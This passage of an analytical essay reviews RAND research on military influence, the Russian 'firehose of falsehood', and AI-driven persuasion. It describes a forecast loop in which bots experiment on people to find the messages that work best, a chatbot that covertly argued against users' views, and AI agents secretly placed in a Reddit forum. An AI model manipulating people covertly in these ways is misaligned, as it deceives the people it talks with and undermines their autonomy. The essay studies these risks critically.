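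Other writers think the military does too little. Malzac (2022) argues that democracies cannot shut off misinformation without giving up free expression, so a purely defensive strategy will fail. He proposes "influence forward", modeled on the Pentagon's policy of "defend forward" against hackers. Small Wars Journal's *The Ethical Imperative of Information* (2025) argues from just war theory that information can avert armed conflict or achieve a country's aims with less suffering. This argument is persuasive where the alternative is force, but much military influence takes place in peacetime, when the alternative to a covert message is an open one or silence.

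US allies also worry about side effects. HCSS's *Balancing act* (2023), a Dutch study of the ethics and law of influencing behavior in military operations, examines dilemmas including spill-over to unintended audiences, privacy and the dehumanization of target groups.

### What to call the field

Paul's interest in who does what led him to question the term "information operations." In *Is It Time to Abandon the Term Information Operations?* (2019), he noted that revised doctrine had already stopped using the term and recommended formally abolishing it.

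His main reason was that the term meant two things. Formally, information operations was a staff function whose officers planned and coordinated the work of specialists in fields such as leaflets or cyber operations. But anyone who took the term literally would expect those officers to design the leaflet or probe the network themselves. Facebook had made matters worse in 2017 by defining information operations as organized efforts to "distort" political sentiment, and Paul thought most of the public understood the term roughly that way.

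The services also disagreed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *An Extended Discussion on an Important Question*, the Air Force and Navy tended to think of technical attacks on the flow of information, while the Army and Marine Corps tended to think of interactions between people.

Paul did not expect a new label to achieve much by itself. One further option was to bring the scattered specialists into a single information force, which would give coordinators authority over the people they coordinate and make them "taskers" instead of "askers". Another was to make information part of the work of the main intelligence, operations and plans staffs. Paul had made a similar point in his 2011 testimony, when he said that a plan that includes strategic communication is better than a separate strategic communication plan.

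The Air Force's experience supports his doubts about labels. The service had settled on "information warfare", and in 2019 it set up a numbered air force, a large operational command, as its hub. In 2024, Demus, Bodine-Baron and colleagues still judged its approach "nascent" in *Operationalizing U.S. Air Force Information Warfare*. RAND found that the service had never published formal requirements defining who was responsible for what, which frustrated and confused the specialists and the units they worked with, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Risks Defeat By Neglecting Information Warfare*. Paul is the fifth of ten authors, so the RAND report is weak evidence of his own views.

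The vocabulary has kept changing since then. The newest addition is "cognitive", as in "cognitive warfare" and "cognitive security". A white paper by the Information Professionals Association (2025) promotes "cognitive deterrence" and "information operations" in the same sentence, six years after Paul proposed dropping the latter term. Paul has used "cognitive" too. In an undated podcast, the Information Professionals Association's *#160 Christopher Paul and Mike Williams of the Journal of Cognitive Security*, he and a retired Army information operations officer introduced a peer-reviewed journal on how to influence large groups of media users and protect them from influence. By the standard Paul set in 2019, the word will help only if it changes who plans these activities and has authority over them.

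### Did the work change doctrine?

According to the biography that accompanies the podcast, Paul's work has "influenced defense doctrine and policy in the United States and internationally", but the biography gives no example. The clearest proof would be a doctrinal manual that cites his work or adopts a proposal that began with him. His best-known proposals are hard to test this way. Doctrine writers had moved away from "information operations" before Paul's 2019 article, which responded to their revisions. If manuals now ask commanders for an information end state, they are using an idea that Paul spread but Murphy originated.

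There is better evidence that the military wanted his work for training. A Pentagon office sponsored *Dominating Duffer's Domain* on behalf of the Marine Corps, as a teaching text on what information operations should contribute to planning. It is one of a long line of military teaching stories with "Duffer" in the title, on subjects from urban combat to logistics. Officers may well have learned from it, but a teaching text isn't binding, and the sponsorship doesn't show that anyone changed how they plan.

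## Russian propaganda and AI-driven manipulation

Paul advised the US military to persuade without falsehood and to keep its messages consistent. Russian propagandists did neither and still seemed to be effective. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016), which Paul wrote with RAND behavioral scientist Miriam Matthews, uses research in experimental psychology to explain why. The paper covers Russian messaging since the 2008 incursion into Georgia, particularly on the 2014 annexation of Crimea and the conflicts in Ukraine and Syria.

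### Four features of the firehose

Russian propaganda comes in large quantities and through many channels at once, including television, news websites and paid commenters who pose as ordinary users. Paul and Matthews cite research showing that people find a message more persuasive when several sources deliver it, especially if the sources give different arguments for the same conclusion. People tend to assume that different sources have examined a question independently, and an office that runs 50 fake accounts can exploit that assumption.

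Russian propaganda is also rapid, continuous and repetitive. Propagandists who don't check facts can publish before those who do. People tend to accept the first account they hear and favor it when a conflicting one arrives. Repetition makes the account familiar, and people are more likely to believe a familiar statement, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Volume, speed and repetition would also help an honest campaign, and Paul and Matthews were not surprised that these methods work.

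Paul and Matthews explain why propaganda that disregards the truth can work, despite the usual advice that a source caught lying loses its audience. They argue that people are poor judges of what is true and often rely on shortcuts, such as whether a claim is familiar or seems to come with evidence. People may also remember a claim after forgetting where they heard it, so a source they distrusted at the time can still influence them later.

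The last feature is indifference to consistency. Russian outlets offered several explanations for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Vladimir Putin first denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian and later admitted it. Audiences can overlook such contradictions if they see or assume a good reason for the change, such as new information. But in the same research, inconsistency hurts a source when people examine its messages closely. The evidence therefore suggests that contradictions may do propagandists little harm, but gives much less reason to think they help.

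### Why rebuttal might fail

Paul and Matthews did not expect a "squirt gun of truth" to do much against a firehose of falsehood. Rebuttals usually arrive after people have formed a first impression, and false information can keep affecting people's reasoning even after they learn it has been retracted. Fact-checkers also take longer to refute a story than propagandists take to invent another.

They recommended warning audiences about misinformation in advance, or reaching them first with the truth. They also advised governments to counter the effects of propaganda instead of its individual claims. For example, if Russian stories aim to weaken support for NATO in a country, NATO's supporters could make the case for the alliance and leave most of the stories unanswered. Their remaining proposals were to compete with Russia for audiences, to increase the flow of information that makes propaganda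 less effective and, in active hostilities, to attack the means of spreading it.

Recent experiments with AI persuaders support the advice on warnings and suggest that warnings work better when they disclose an intent to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covered 60 British policy issues on which chatbots had proved persuasive. A simple label made little difference, but disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect by an estimated two percentage points or more on every issue.

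The evidence on rebuttal is less discouraging than Paul and Matthews expected. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. However, these participants heard the falsehood in only one conversation and were then shown the correction, while social media users may see a false story ten times and never see it corrected.

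### Did the Russian campaigns persuade anyone?

The psychological studies show that techniques like Russia's can change beliefs under controlled conditions, but they do not measure what Russia's campaigns achieved. Paul and Matthews are more cautious about the campaigns, writing that Russia appears to have had some success, either by persuading people or by confusing them and drowning out truthful reporting. Their main example, Crimea, is weak evidence of persuasion because Russia also had soldiers there. To show that the propaganda mattered, a researcher would need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.

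Researchers at Clemson University have since measured part of what was missing by studying a campaign called Storm-1516. It has spread invented stories in the West since 2023 and has links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says the operators usually plant a false claim on a website that imitates a news outlet, support it with forged documents or AI-generated personas, and spread it through anonymous accounts and pro-Kremlin influencers. The campaign clearly has most of the firehose's features, though its stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, were consistent in portraying him as corrupt.

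The Clemson team followed 11 of those stories over about a year and a half. The stories claimed, for example, that Zelenskyy had bought a villa in Egypt and that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before, and nobody could discuss the jewelry story without using the word, so the researchers could measure the story's spread by counting the posts on X that contained both names and comparing the count with the weeks before it appeared. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, said in an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that an average story accounted for about 8 percent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release.

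That is a lot of attention, but a count of keywords includes posts by people who mock or debunk a story as well as posts by people who believe it. The team also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the typical one.

Linvill argues that Storm-1516's operators want to change what people talk about, not necessarily what they believe, partly because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion. This is plausible, and Meduza reports that JD Vance repeated one of the stories. But Linvill is inferring the operators' aims, and they might have hoped to change minds even if the campaign only got attention. On the chain of measures that Paul recommended for US campaigns, the study shows that the message reached people, but not what they believed or did afterward.

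The result supports the firehose model's account of how Russia gets noticed, but it does not test the claim that familiarity leads to belief. It also suggests another problem with rebuttal, which is that an indignant correction adds to the talk about Zelenskyy's jewelry, and that talk may be the aim.

### The 2020 essay on AI

In January 2020, Paul and the RAND sociologist Marek Posard considered what AI would add to such campaigns. *Artificial Intelligence and the Manufacturing of Reality* begins with the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that if people "define situations as real, they are real in their consequences". A bank run is a standard illustration. If enough depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail, their withdrawals may cause it to fail.

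Their example is a 2016 survey in which a third of Americans said the government was concealing what it knew about the "North Dakota Crash", an event the researchers had made up. Some respondents may only have meant that governments generally conceal things, so the survey is better evidence of distrust than of a detailed false belief.

The Soviet military had studied how to exploit such weaknesses since at least the 1960s. Its theory of *reflexive control* describes how to feed people selected information so that they choose, apparently freely, what the manipulator wants. Paul and Posard illustrate it with the Moscow crisis of October 1993, when rebel lawmakers occupied the parliament. The authorities let the rebels take a police communications post, and the authorities then broadcast fake conversations about a plan to storm the building. The parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, responded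 by urging supporters to seize a television station, which gave the authorities a justification for storming the parliament.

Operations like this took careful research on a few targets. So did the East German secret police's campaigns against dissidents, in which officers broke into homes to rearrange the furniture and sent compromising photographs to relatives. Paul and Posard predicted that AI would make such manipulation cheap enough to use on millions of people. The process they described runs in a loop:

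1. Software combines data on people's purchases, searches and posts, and groups similar people together.
2. Automated accounts that pass for human start conversations with them and try different messages.
3. The system records which messages provoke the strongest reactions.
4. It uses the results to write better messages, sends them to similar people and starts again.

In their words, a chatty bot would be "experimenting on you". Over time, it could shift people's attitudes toward other groups or government policy.

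### How the forecast has held up

Paul and Posard were right that AI would make propaganda cheaper to produce. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site doubled its output and its articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The practice has since spread, and *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) describes Russia's use of Chinese AI to spread lies about the war.

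They were less successful at predicting which technology would matter. Their essay focuses mostly on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real examples, so that both improve. These networks were used to make many early deepfakes. For text and conversation, the main tool turned out to be the large language model, which learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of writing. The essay mentions natural language processing only in passing.

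The comparison with adversarial networks doesn't quite fit their loop either. They cast the public as the discriminator, but a discriminator detects fakes, while the people in the loop only react. A system that tries messages and keeps whatever gets the best reaction is closer to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a score. This mistake matters little for the forecast, because the loop doesn't depend on any particular kind of network.

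They also expected personal data to be very useful to propagandists, who could group people by their shopping and viewing habits. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that tailoring them to the recipient added little to the effect of a single generic message. Such grouping may therefore be less useful than the essay assumed.

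#### How persuasive AI became

At least for written conversation, experiments now strongly support the essay's expectation that machines would exploit human weaknesses better than humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated the proposal again. The table shows how much each type of persuader changed agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

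| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, an AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

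Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's lead to how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

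This is probably the best experimental support yet for the claim in the 2016 paper that volume can matter more than truth. But the evidence comes from one attentive conversation with a single partner, while Russian propaganda reaches most people as scattered posts they can scroll past.

When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The team could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and it detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

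#### Slow, covert persuasion

Paul and Posard worried most about people being pushed gradually without noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla came close to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

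Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Exposure probably explains much of the difference, since an economic policy may seldom come up when someone is asking for recipes or help with email. The limited exposure also makes the result informative about the real world, where a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument they did not ask for. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies.

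The experiment does not entirely rule out the 2020 forecast. The chatbot's task was to argue. Paul and Posard thought the most dangerous step was learning from millions of reactions which arguments work, and the published design does not include it. In the best-known public attempt to test AI persuasion on unwitting people online, University of Zurich researchers secretly placed AI agents in a Reddit debating forum. The field experiment was later discontinued. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the agents' tactics.

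The materials for a full loop exist. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of Hackenburg's team work, does not allow the release of most transcripts from their experiments, partly because someone could use transcripts marked with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. But there is no public evidence that a government has run such a loop at scale, let alone that one has worked. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI's success in studies had carried over into politics and found none. Covert campaigns have reasons to stay hidden, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments, but nearly seven years after the essay it should still count as evidence.

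### Identity checks, fees and their limits

Paul and Posard concentrated on fake accounts because they reasoned that manipulators will always need a way to deliver their messages, whatever technology they use to write them. Governments could set standards for checking users' identities and enforce them with fines or tax breaks, or could tax platforms for each new account. The US Securities and Exchange Commission could set standards for how publicly traded platforms report their authentic, active users. Platforms could also choose to verify identities or charge a small fee to open an account. Paul and Posard conceded that platforms had little incentive to do so, because they earn more advertising revenue when they have more active accounts, whether or not real people run them.

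A fee would deter some operators more than others. X recently removed a network of 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix. Opening that many at a dollar each would cost $200,000, which might ruin a spammer but is a small expense for an intelligence service. As Paul and Posard recognized, the payment records might be more useful than the fee because they could help investigators trace the operator. The essay does not address the problem that strict identity checks would create for dissidents under repressive governments, who often need accounts that nobody can connect to them.

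Storm-1516 exposes a larger gap in identity checks, because its stories spread through influencers and then through ordinary users who believe them, all of whom could pass. Paul has also made a proposal that better fits this stage, arguing that platforms should use algorithms to help users before they post, when someone about to share a false story can still reconsider. Such help could be valuable, given how poorly Hackenburg's participants recognized false claims. But the software would have to recognize a newly invented story within hours, and platforms would have to accept that some users will post less.

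Propagandists can now also reach people through AI chatbots, without using social media accounts. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested questions, both repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers. GDI, which studies disinformation, chose topics on which the models were likely to do badly, so the figure does not measure their accuracy in general. But a chatbot that finds only one account of an event may pass it on to a user who never sees the original site, and identity checks on social media would not prevent that. The 2016 advice to reach people first with the truth applies better here, because a reliable article on a neglected subject gives the chatbot another account to find.
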